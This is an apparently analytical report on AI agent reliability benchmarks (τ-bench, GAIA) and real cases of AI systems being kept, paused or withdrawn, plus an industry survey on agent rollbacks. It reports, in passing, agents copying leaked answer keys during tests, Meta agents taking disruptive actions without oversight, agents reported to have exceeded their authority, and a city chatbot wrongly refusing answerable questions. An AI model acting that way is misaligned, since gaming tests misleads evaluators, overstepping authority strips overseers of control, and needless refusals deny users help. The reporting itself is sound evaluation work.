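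An error in an earlier version of the study also reveals the gap between pass@k and pass^k. As Princeton University explains, the original formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so the published consistency figure was the share of tasks on which all attempts ended the same way. For GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 67.7% and an old-style consistency of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks. On the other 12, the agent both succeeded and failed at least once in five attempts. Its pass@5 was therefore 46 percentage points above its pass^5, with its accuracy between the two.

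Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for some cases may be that weak models fail the same tasks every time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an outcome consistency of 0.84 but an accuracy of only 12.9%. On τ-bench, the figures in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* imply that the model failed 16 to 18 of the 26 tasks in all three attempts.

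Agents were more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its choice of actions and 0.53 for their order. Variation in order makes an agent's work harder to audit, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since several orders may lead to the right result. Resource use also varied. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and time was about half their mean.

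The models differed much more in their robustness to paraphrased instructions than to tool errors, especially on GAIA, where prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.2's score of 0.73 there means it lost 27% of its normal accuracy when the same questions were worded untidily. Rabanser and colleagues think paraphrasing matters less on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from the answer with every step.

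Some of the paraphrases weren't quite equivalent to the originals, though. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a published paraphrase mentions France and Paris, which gives away part of the answer. Also, because scores are capped at 1, a chance drop in accuracy lowers an agent's score, but a chance rise above its normal accuracy has no effect. Small differences between models may therefore be meaningless, but a loss of more than a quarter is probably real.

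The safety results improved over time. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken the rules, so these figures include its mistakes.

### Better calibration, mixed discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence by asking each agent for a number from 0 to 100 after it had finished, with its full history in view. They told it to consider factors such as whether it had run into errors and how clear the task was. They chose this method because it is the only one that most users of commercial models can apply.

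Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than early ones on both benchmarks. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse. The two GPT models in the table follow this pattern. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench gives agents more clues, because the simulated customer reacts to what they do, while it is harder to foresee how difficult an open web search will be.

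The improvement on τ-bench is uncertain because GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of its 78 runs, and those failures came from seven or eight tasks. An AUROC based on so few tasks could easily change with a different selection of tasks. The lack of progress on GAIA is clearer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, has an AUROC of 0.57 there, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, while Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest, has 0.73.

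Much of the better calibration on τ-bench comes from higher accuracy. An agent's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the agent is overconfident at every level. Assuming these agents were, Claude 3 Haiku averaged about 88% confidence with a 21% success rate, GPT-5.2 about 88% with 60%, and GPT-5.5 about 90% with 80%. ECE fell from 0.67 to 0.11 because success rates rose while confidence hardly changed.

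Gemini 3.5 Flash has a higher calibration score than most of the older models, even though its stated confidence was little more informative than claiming 100% every time. It answers 79.2% of the GAIA questions correctly, so constant 100% confidence would have given it an ECE and a Brier score of 0.21 each. The actual values are 0.21 and 0.20. Its calibration score on the dashboard is 0.79.

On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents had a worse Brier score than they would have had by always giving their overall success rate as their confidence. One did about equally well, and two did better, including GPT-5.5, which scored 0.20 against 0.23. Most of these agents' stated confidence was therefore less useful as a probability than their past success rate would have been. The confidence figures could still help rank results by how likely they were to be correct, since the AUROC was above 0.7 for most agents.

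Some recent models were not overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues singled out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA and found that its successor, Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident there. A newer model can therefore need the opposite correction from its predecessor.

The paper's appendix describes the τ-bench results less favorably than the main text does. Its captions say that all the agents are severely overconfident and that most agents' confidence scores carry no information about correctness. These descriptions don't fit GPT-5.5's results on the 26 corrected tasks, and are closer to older results on the full set of 50, for which Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists ECE values from 0.26 to 0.71 and AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.67.

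### Wrong answer keys

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 for their main results. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set. Others required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some requested actions that were impossible because the dates had passed.

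Errors like these make a good agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent does 90% of its tasks correctly and states 90% confidence each time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a fifth of the answer keys reject correct work, its measured success rate is 72%, and it appears overconfident by 18 percentage points. Such errors can also lower an agent's AUROC, as can software tests that reject correct patches.

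GPT-5.2 with the xhigh setting was run on both versions of the test. The figures for the full set come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*.

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| ECE | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.22 |

These figures imply that the agent's success rate, measured against the answer keys, was about 34% on the 24 tasks with errors, half its rate on the others. Its mean confidence was only slightly lower on the tasks with errors, at about 81% compared with 87% on the rest, if it was overconfident at every level.

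Removing the faulty tasks changed other agents' results in the same direction. The Brier score of OpenAI's o1 improved from 0.36 to 0.25, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model. Consistency did not improve reliably across agents, which makes sense, because an agent that does the right thing every time will fail every time if the task's answer key is wrong.

Wrong answer keys probably don't explain the whole difference. An agent ought to lower its confidence when a request is ambiguous or refers to a date in the past, but GPT-5.2 did so only slightly. Some of the removed tasks may also have been harder than the rest. Even without them, the agent was still overconfident by up to 19 points.

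CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, has the same problem as τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it with a different agent program, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. Princeton University's *HAL* page now describes the benchmark as solved.

An answer key can also make an agent look better than it is if the agent finds it. In earlier GAIA runs, the file with the correct answer was in a directory the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. An agent that copies the answer is right every time and has good reason to be confident, so leaks can inflate accuracy, consistency and apparent calibration together. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies before the final runs.

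### Why calibration looks worse on coding tasks

Even so, these agents look much better calibrated than those Kaddour and colleagues tested on software repairs, where three models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points after finishing the work. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models can't be the main reason for the difference. It was overconfident by 34 points on the repairs but notably well calibrated on GAIA.

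Low success rates are one likely reason, but they can't be the whole explanation either. The three models completed only 22% to 35% of the repairs, which left far more room for overconfidence than GPT-5.5 had on τ-bench. But GPT-5.2 succeeded on 33% of GAIA tasks, about the same rate as GPT-5.2-Codex on the repairs. Its ECE was 0.19, so its overconfidence was at most 19 points, compared with 38 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

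The type of task probably matters a lot. GPT-5.2's mean confidence was at most 52% on GAIA, compared with roughly 88% on τ-bench, so it did respond to how hard the questions were. An agent can often tell that a search has failed, because a page doesn't load or none of the results contains the fact it needs. But a faulty patch can look just like a good one until someone runs the right test. This would also explain why even recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were hardly better than chance at judging finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

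The way Rabanser and colleagues asked the question may have helped too. They asked the agent that had done the work and reminded it to think about errors and missing steps. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the model, and when they told it to look for bugs, its estimates became lower and better calibrated. But Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent that had done the work, on coding tasks, and still found that most models were overconfident, so asking the agent itself isn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

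To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same models both kinds of task, with the same prompt and similar success rates. Until then, an organisation has little reason to assume that an agent that is well calibrated on web research will be equally so on coding.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Measuring reliability is useful as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as much as agents C and D. Rabanser and colleagues accept in an appendix that it would become unnecessary at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always claims 100% confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and will probably remain so, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

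How much they can differ depends on the accuracy. If attempts are independent, pass^5 can't be higher than A or lower than A⁵:

| Accuracy | Lowest pass^5 | Highest pass^5 | Lowest outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A measure of consistency adds little when accuracy is 99%, but it adds a great deal at 80%, the highest average accuracy on the dashboard. The objection is therefore stronger for easy, well-defined tasks than for difficult ones, and agents may soon be accurate enough for it to apply to some easy tasks. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents, for example, completed nearly all single requests on sound code, but clearly fewer when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

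The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 support both sides. On τ-bench, the number of tasks solved every time rose along with accuracy, which fits the objection. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled, but outcome consistency did not meaningfully improve and AUROC fell slightly. This doesn't refute the objection, because an accuracy of 63% is still far from the limit.

Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a high benchmark score may depend on the exact wording and format of the tasks. If so, the score partly reflects familiarity with the test, and the agent may do worse with real customers. Repeating the original tasks wouldn't reveal this, so the study also tests agents with paraphrased tasks and changed data formats.

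The success rate an owner requires also limits how long a task can be. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no repairs, it will complete at least half of its tasks if they have 13 steps or fewer. It will complete at least 80% only if they have four or fewer. A claim that an agent can handle tasks of a certain length therefore means little without a stated success rate.

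Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, and recommend reporting how often all of k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues agree about accuracy but doubt that the engineering definition can apply to agents yet, because there is no fixed set of requests, no stable environment and no agreed definition of failure. They offer their twelve metrics as a temporary substitute.

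An organisation with a narrow use for an agent can gather some of the missing evidence itself. An airline, for example, can list the requests its agent will handle, the tools it may use and the results that count as failure, and then run those requests repeatedly. But Pan and colleagues note that such evidence may no longer hold once the model, its instructions or its tools change. The airline would therefore have to repeat the affected tests after each update.

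## Cases of pilots and deployments that were paused, withdrawn or kept

An airline that tested its agent in this way would still have to decide how many errors to accept. News reports and official audits describe five decisions about whether to keep or extend an AI system, made in 2025 and 2026 by the cities of New York and Seattle, Canada's tax agency, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Only Meta's two systems are agents. The chatbots in New York and Canada just answer questions, and Seattle's employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant mainly to draft text and summarise notes.

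In the table, a pause is a temporary stop, a rollback is a return to a narrower or earlier system, and a withdrawal is permanent.

| System | Agent? | Published accuracy | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot, New York City | No | 85% to 93%, from the city's own grading | Withdrawal | "Functionally unusable", and cost |
| Charlie, Canada Revenue Agency | No | 2 of 6 questions (old version), about 90% in tests before release (new version) | Continued and extended | Judged a success, with a 90% accuracy target |
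| Project OT, Meta | Yes | None | Cancellation of a second round of job cuts | Not every scenario was meant to go ahead |
| Muse telephone calls, Meta | Yes | None for the AI alone | Rollback of hidden human callers | Lack of proper disclosure |
| Copilot, Seattle | No | None | Pause of the citywide rollout | A new mayor's priorities |

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in 2026, but the Associated Press and others reported that it did so because agents had exceeded their authority, not because their work was inaccurate.

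### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it gave unlawful advice. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it said that employers could take part of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. It gave its wrong answers confidently. The tests didn't measure how often such errors occurred.

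The city kept the chatbot running. Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix it, and officials soon added a notice telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. By January 2026, visitors had to accept its limitations before they could use it. Such a notice is the same for every answer, so, like the relabelled Agent A's constant 40%, it can't help users tell which answers are wrong.

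Officials also improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. By the summer of 2025 it was wrongly refusing many questions. The city's technology office reviewed 48 that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered, including one asking who the mayor was, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

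Refusing to answer is useful if a system does it mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. MyCity's refusals seem to have depended partly on chance and wording. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked the same question again and got a detailed answer. It also failed to give a useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The comptroller's office pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

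The technology office replied that the chatbot's weekly accuracy was over 95%. The auditors objected that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts recorded in its system, rather than by the larger number of questions users had asked. For example, if users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 930 of them, and reviewers mark 890 answers as accurate, the accuracy is 96% of recorded prompts but 89% of questions asked. The auditors divided by questions asked and calculated weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

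Even these lower figures depend on the city's own grading, which the auditors had reason to doubt. The city left answers it had classed as having "room for improvement" out of its accuracy rate, and its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, though the auditors had easily found some. The 85% to 93% in the table is therefore the city's estimate with one error corrected, not an independent measurement.

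The two sides also disagreed about what users thought. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The technology office reported about 2.25%, roughly the 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. But people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, so 71% may be too high for users as a whole. With so few ratings, the true share could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

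Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office on 1 January 2026. At a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. Vice's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026) dates the press conference to 28 January. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down. The notice on its page said only that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website.

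Accuracy and cost are hard to separate as reasons for the withdrawal. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the budget gap, and Mamdani said that saving it couldn't close the gap. It is also unclear what the city saved, because the reported cost of nearly $600,000 was for building the chatbot's foundations, and The Markup could not establish what it cost to run. Mamdani's spokesperson said that a member of the mayor's transition team had read the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. The errors therefore probably contributed to the withdrawal through published examples of bad advice. In the remarks that The Markup reported, neither the mayor nor his spokesperson cited an error rate.

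### The Canada Revenue Agency's Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency has used the name Charlie for two systems. A minister announced the first in February 2020 as a tool for general questions about filing taxes, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). It was rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so unlike a language model it didn't generate new text. In November 2025 the agency upgraded Charlie to a generative system. The $18 million is the total spent since 2018–19, so much of it went to the older version.

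Canada's auditor general, who reviews government departments for Parliament, tested the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, as part of a wider audit of the agency's call centres. The audit report, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), found that Charlie answered two of six tax questions correctly, while other AI tools on the public web answered five of six correctly. Charlie's answers were also short and gave little context.

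News reports gave this as an error rate of 66%, but six questions are too few for such a precise figure. If they were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and that of the other tools from about 36% to almost 100%. The test also came before the November upgrade, so it is weak evidence about a system the agency has since replaced and doesn't show how accurate language models are at the agency's work.

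The agency reported that the generative version was about 90% accurate in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, but its accuracy in live use remained unverified. Western Standard reported that internal records, released under Canada's access-to-information law, set 90% as the target. The target is only the accuracy the agency would accept, so Charlie's live error rate could be higher or lower than the 10% the newspaper inferred from it.

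A report dated 29 October found that 63.6% of users who left feedback had had a negative experience, and many had asked to speak to a person. Charlie had sent people to obsolete tax forms and wrongly told them that they could still change their direct-deposit details by telephone. It also failed to help with common questions, such as whether a tax return had arrived. The report seems to date from just before the November upgrade, so the generative version may be better.

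Some of the dissatisfaction had little to do with accuracy. The agency's officials said many users expected Charlie to solve their problem, not just tell them where to find information. Charlie had no access to individual accounts, so even a correct general answer was of little use to someone who needed to know what had happened to their own return.

Charlie did sometimes signal doubt about a particular question. When a taxpayer asked what an "OCCR underpayment" was, it replied that this might be outside its expertise. Unlike a general notice, such a reply can help a user decide when to look elsewhere. But nobody has published how often Charlie gave this warning, or whether it did so more often on questions it would have answered wrongly, and one example isn't enough to measure its discrimination.

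The Canada Revenue Agency counted its chatbot as a success and kept it. In October 2025 it was already preparing to let the generative version draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). A wider range of questions will probably include harder ones, and accuracy measured with the smaller set of pages may not carry over to them.

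### The accuracy of the agency's staff

Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on what taxpayers would get instead. The auditors placed 167 calls to the agency between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. They also checked a sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers, who asked either general questions or questions about their own accounts. The table shows how often the staff's answers were accurate.

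| Area | Auditors' test calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Staff did much worse on the test calls than on the recorded calls. The auditors asked only about general tax matters, which accounted for only about a fifth of the calls that staff answered. Many of the real callers wanted help with the agency's online portal. The results for general questions in the recorded calls are also imprecise, because the sample had only 51 calls in each area. If a fifth of those were general, each percentage is based on about ten calls.

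The auditors asked Charlie six questions, split evenly between the three areas. When the areas are weighted equally, the staff averaged 42% correct on the test calls, compared with 33% for Charlie. With so few questions, this difference is well within chance, so the audit gives no good reason to think that even the old Charlie was less accurate than the staff on general questions. Western Standard quoted a human error rate of up to 46%, which fits the auditors' result for business taxes, but the staff were wrong 83% of the time on individual taxes.

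The generative version is harder to compare with the staff, because the agency's tests may have used easier questions than the auditors did. Its reported 90% is higher than the staff's average on general questions in both samples, which was 42% in the test calls and 73% in the recorded ones. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the staff and the chatbot and have the same people grade both.

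Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% for its own staff, far above what the auditors found in their test calls. Lenient grading explains only part of the gap. In a sample of evaluations of business tax calls, the agency had rated 100% of answers accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and 50% complete. For individual taxes, the agency's figure was 87%, while the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. One evaluator had marked a call as accurate after checking only one answer, when the others were wrong. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions, since the agency evaluated ordinary calls and the auditors asked only about general tax matters. A chatbot's score of 90% before release could be too high for the same reasons.

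Taxpayers who gave up on the chatbot, Charlie, also faced a long wait. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, callers who chose to speak to a person waited 31 minutes on average, and the agency answered only 18% of calls within its 15-minute target. It redirected another 8.6 million calls to automated services without giving callers the option of speaking to a person. The auditors noted that Charlie reduces pressure on the call centres, which gives the agency a practical reason to keep it even if some of its answers are wrong.

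The agency's incentives may matter too. Its commissioner, Bob Hamilton, has maintained that the agency isn't liable when taxpayers lose money by following wrong information from its staff. If the same applies to the chatbot, taxpayers bear most of the cost of the chatbot's errors, while the agency benefits from answering fewer calls.

After the audit, an assistant commissioner told members of Parliament that the agency was looking to AI and better training to help call-centre workers give more accurate answers, Global News (2025) reported. Workers could catch some of an AI tool's mistakes before they reached callers, but staff who get most general questions on individual taxes wrong may not recognise a wrong suggestion.

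### Meta's plan to reorganise around agents

The agency had an accuracy figure for its chatbot, but no error rate is public for the agents in Meta's internal programme, which involved far more people. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, describes Project OT (Organization Transformation), which Meta's leaders worked out in January 2026. Agents would take over much of the company's daily work, supervised by smaller teams. In the most drastic scenarios, some teams would shrink by up to 60%. Meta planned two rounds of changes, in May and November.

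On the night of 19 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, halted planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta still laid off 10% of its employees the next day. The plan he cancelled depended on better agents, but Meta continued to use the agents it already had.

Internal figures suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected gains. Code changes to Meta's internal software and infrastructure were up 220% on the previous year, but the number of new or improved features that reached users was up only 36%, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters findings. Major technical and security incidents had risen by 40%, and the time employees spent dealing with them by 70%. In April an employee warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

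These figures are not error rates. A rise of 220% means 3.2 times as many code changes, so each feature took about 2.4 times as many changes as before. This suggests that each change achieved less, but the extra changes may have been harmless. Incidents rose much less than code changes, so there were about 56% fewer incidents per change and roughly the same number per feature. Meta could have had more incidents because it was changing more code, even if each change had become safer. Finding out whether agents made more mistakes than people would require comparing changes of similar size and difficulty made by both.

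The figures also don't show why Zuckerberg changed course, and Reuters was unable to find out. The agents' poor results were one possible reason, but employees were also in open revolt over the plan, and some investors were asking what the company had gained from its spending on AI. Meta said only that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

Other outlets were less cautious than Reuters. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* attributed the decision to technology that did not deliver, and Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, blamed AI that wasn't good enough. Both articles drew on the Reuters investigation, which did not reach that conclusion, so they are not independent evidence for it.

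Some of the evidence against the agents also came too late to have influenced the decision. Hackers exploited Meta's AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts in June, a month after Zuckerberg cancelled the second round. In July he acknowledged that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected, though he still expected more benefits within three to six months. His statement is consistent with the agents' performance having played a part in the decision, but he may have formed his view of their progress after May.

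There is no public record of whether Meta's agents expressed doubt about their work. Such warnings probably would not have helped engineers find many of the faults, given how poorly models judged finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

### Hidden human callers at Meta

Meta also made a personal agent called Muse, which it released to the public in September 2026. Muse can send emails, shop and book travel. Users could also have it phone American businesses, for example to book a haircut or check whether a shop had an item in stock. Meta then began a test in which human contractors quietly placed some of the calls, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta enabled the test for half of its employees, who could opt out.

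One employee asked Muse to call his insurance company and found that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." Better reasoning might not solve this problem, because the uncertainty comes from outside the model, as when another customer buys a seat before the agent can book it.

A Meta vice-president wrote that in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said the AI's own rate was lower but gave no figure, so the size of the gap isn't public. The share of failed calls in which Muse itself made a mistake isn't public either.

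Employees objected to the test mainly over privacy, because human callers in a call centre might receive sensitive information. One employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, learned from the transcript that the human caller had made a racist reference. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly and said it had "rolled back this feature" for now. A spokesperson said employees' response had been overwhelmingly positive and Meta would release the feature only when it was ready, with proper disclosure.

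The rollback thus removed the people who were making the agent more successful. Accuracy wasn't the reason for removing them, though it may be why Meta brought them in. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a Meta employee who feared coverage saying that the company's AI "is not good enough so they still need humans".

Hidden helpers also make it harder to judge an agent from its results. Suppose an AI and human callers each place half the calls, and the AI succeeds on 60% of its calls while the humans succeed on 96% of theirs. Users will see a success rate of 78% and may credit it all to the AI. If the AI stated 78% confidence, it would appear perfectly calibrated, although it would be overconfident by 18 percentage points on its own calls. Someone assessing a pilot therefore needs to know which work people did.

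### A pause after good feedback in Seattle

Seattle paused a plan to offer Copilot to all city staff from late February 2026, even though the users who answered its survey were satisfied. The city had given 500 employees access, and 185 of them responded to the survey. According to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026), they reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week, and the city's technology department found the tool especially useful for editing documents, summarising notes and research.

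Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January, stopped the expansion. A spokesperson for the technology department said the new administration wanted the city's direction on AI to reflect its own priorities. The spokesperson also mentioned privacy, security and clear benefits for employees, but did not mention errors. Cost was probably not the reason, since the city's Microsoft subscription already included Copilot. The 500 testers kept their access, which suggests the city had not found the tool dangerously inaccurate.

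The survey doesn't show that Copilot was accurate either. It covers only 37% of the testers, who estimated their own hours saved. Someone who accepts a summary without checking it saves more time than someone who checks it and finds a mistake, so uncritical users may report the largest savings. Seattle's policy requires a person to check all AI-generated content, but the published findings don't include the number of errors those checks caught.

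### How far accuracy explains the decisions

Only two of the five cases, MyCity and Charlie, have a measured error rate for the AI system itself, and neither system is an agent. Charlie's owner, which kept the system, is also the only one known to have set an accuracy target in advance. A measured error rate was not the stated reason for any of the pauses, rollbacks or withdrawals. Documented errors clearly contributed to the withdrawal in New York, and they may have contributed to Meta's cancellation of job cuts.

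The published accuracy figures can't explain why one city called its MyCity chatbot unusable while the Canadian agency called Charlie a success. MyCity's corrected weekly rates of 85% to 93% fall on both sides of Charlie's 90% target. The two organisations may have graded answers differently, and an average also counts all errors equally. Advice to take workers' tips could lead an employer to break the law, while a link to an obsolete form might waste a taxpayer's afternoon. An organisation that sets an accuracy target would benefit from setting a separate, stricter one for errors that could lead people to break the law.

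New mayors made both cities' decisions. New York's withdrew a chatbot that had stayed in service for well over a year after the newsrooms reported its unlawful advice, while Seattle's paused a tool that had good reviews. A new mayor has less reason to defend a predecessor's project, so the timing of such decisions may depend as much on politics as on performance.

These cases also can't show how common such decisions are, and surveys are better suited to measuring that. Newspapers cover failures at well-known organisations, and public bodies are subject to audits and access-to-information laws. A company that quietly ends a small pilot, or whose agent works well, may leave no public trace. Other organisations may have paused agents over error rates that they measured but didn't publish.

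It is even harder to tell whether miscalibration caused any of the decisions. None of the five systems has a published record that pairs its confidence in each answer or task with the result. MyCity gave wrong answers confidently, but to know whether its tone could help users spot errors, the city would have had to compare how confident the chatbot sounded when it was right and when it was wrong.

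New York could have checked whether its chatbot's wrong answers tended to have lower confidence. The chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in two months, and the technology office was already reviewing answers every week. The office would also have needed to record a confidence figure for each answer and grade a random sample of several hundred. If wrong answers did tend to have lower confidence, the city could have sent the questions with the lowest-confidence answers to its staff instead of withdrawing the chatbot.

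## Surveys of organisations that use agents

By surveying managers, researchers can learn about pilots that companies ended without news coverage. The largest recent survey of this kind comes from Sinch, a Swedish company that sells the infrastructure businesses use to send messages and make calls. Sinch (2026) reported in a May press release that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicated with customers.

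### What the 74% refers to

Sinch commissioned and paid for the survey, and an independent panel recruited the respondents. The 2,527 respondents were directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all responsible for the use of AI in customer communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey left out organisations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to.

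In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 74% of the organisations that had deployed an agent answered yes when asked whether one had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The press release gives the 74% as a share of all enterprises, which ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reported as "three-quarters of companies".

The 74% rollback figure almost certainly covers only organisations that had deployed an agent. Only 62% of the organisations surveyed had an agent live, and the list of answers had no option for a company that had never deployed one. In the Latin American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox*, 49% of Mexican organisations had a live agent and 85% reported a rollback. It's much more likely that the 85% covers only companies that had deployed an agent, because if both figures were shares of all Mexican respondents,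 at least 36% would have had to withdraw an agent and have none running now. Worldwide, 74% of 62% is about 46%, so slightly under half of the organisations surveyed reported a rollback.

If the 74% covers companies with an agent live at the time of the survey, their rollbacks must have been temporary or partial, or have affected one agent among several. Sinch screened out organisations with no plans to use AI, so the survey would have missed a company that shut down its only agent and gave up on the idea. It therefore provides little evidence about permanent withdrawals like New York's.

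### Accuracy among the causes

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) lists all the answers. Its percentages are shares of everyone who answered the question, so the last column of the table shows them recalculated as shares of those who reported a rollback.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of reported rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, personal data exposed | 31% | 42% |
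| Yes, hallucination or brand risk | 22% | 30% |
| Yes, lack of auditability | 16% | 22% |
| Yes, other governance reason | 4% | 5% |
| No | 24% | |
| Don't know | 2% | |

Sinch mixes up the two columns when it says that 16% of rollbacks can't be fully diagnosed. The share of rollbacks is 22%, and the 16% is a share of organisations.

Fewer than a third of the organisations that reported a rollback gave hallucination or brand risk as the reason, so inaccuracy appears to be a minority cause. The true share could be lower or higher than 30%, because the survey categories don't separate inaccuracy from other problems. An agent that makes an offensive remark is a brand risk even if everything it says is true. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record and reads it out, that is an error, but the organisation would probably report it as a data leak.

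The survey question covers only governance failures, so a company that withdrew an agent for solving too few customers' problems may have answered "no". Each company also apparently gave only one reason, even if it had rolled back several agents for different reasons.

The share of organisations that blamed hallucination or brand risk was similar across the regions with published figures, at 22% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 23% in North America and 24% in Latin America. The share that blamed data exposure varied much more, from 23% in North America to 41% in Latin America, and this accounts for most of the difference between those two regions' overall rollback rates.

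Sinch's explanations for these differences are not very convincing. The EMEA edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* attributes the region's low share of data leaks to compliance with the EU's data protection law. Yet Sinch also attributes France's high share, 42%, to enforcement by the French data protection regulator. Both could be true, since a strict regulator might prevent some leaks and force companies to act on the rest, but the survey tested neither explanation.

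### Why well-governed companies report more rollbacks

The rollback rate was 81% among respondents who said they had fully mature guardrails, the rules and filters that limit what an agent can do. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, says that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner." If he is right, a company that doesn't monitor its agent may keep a faulty one running without noticing.

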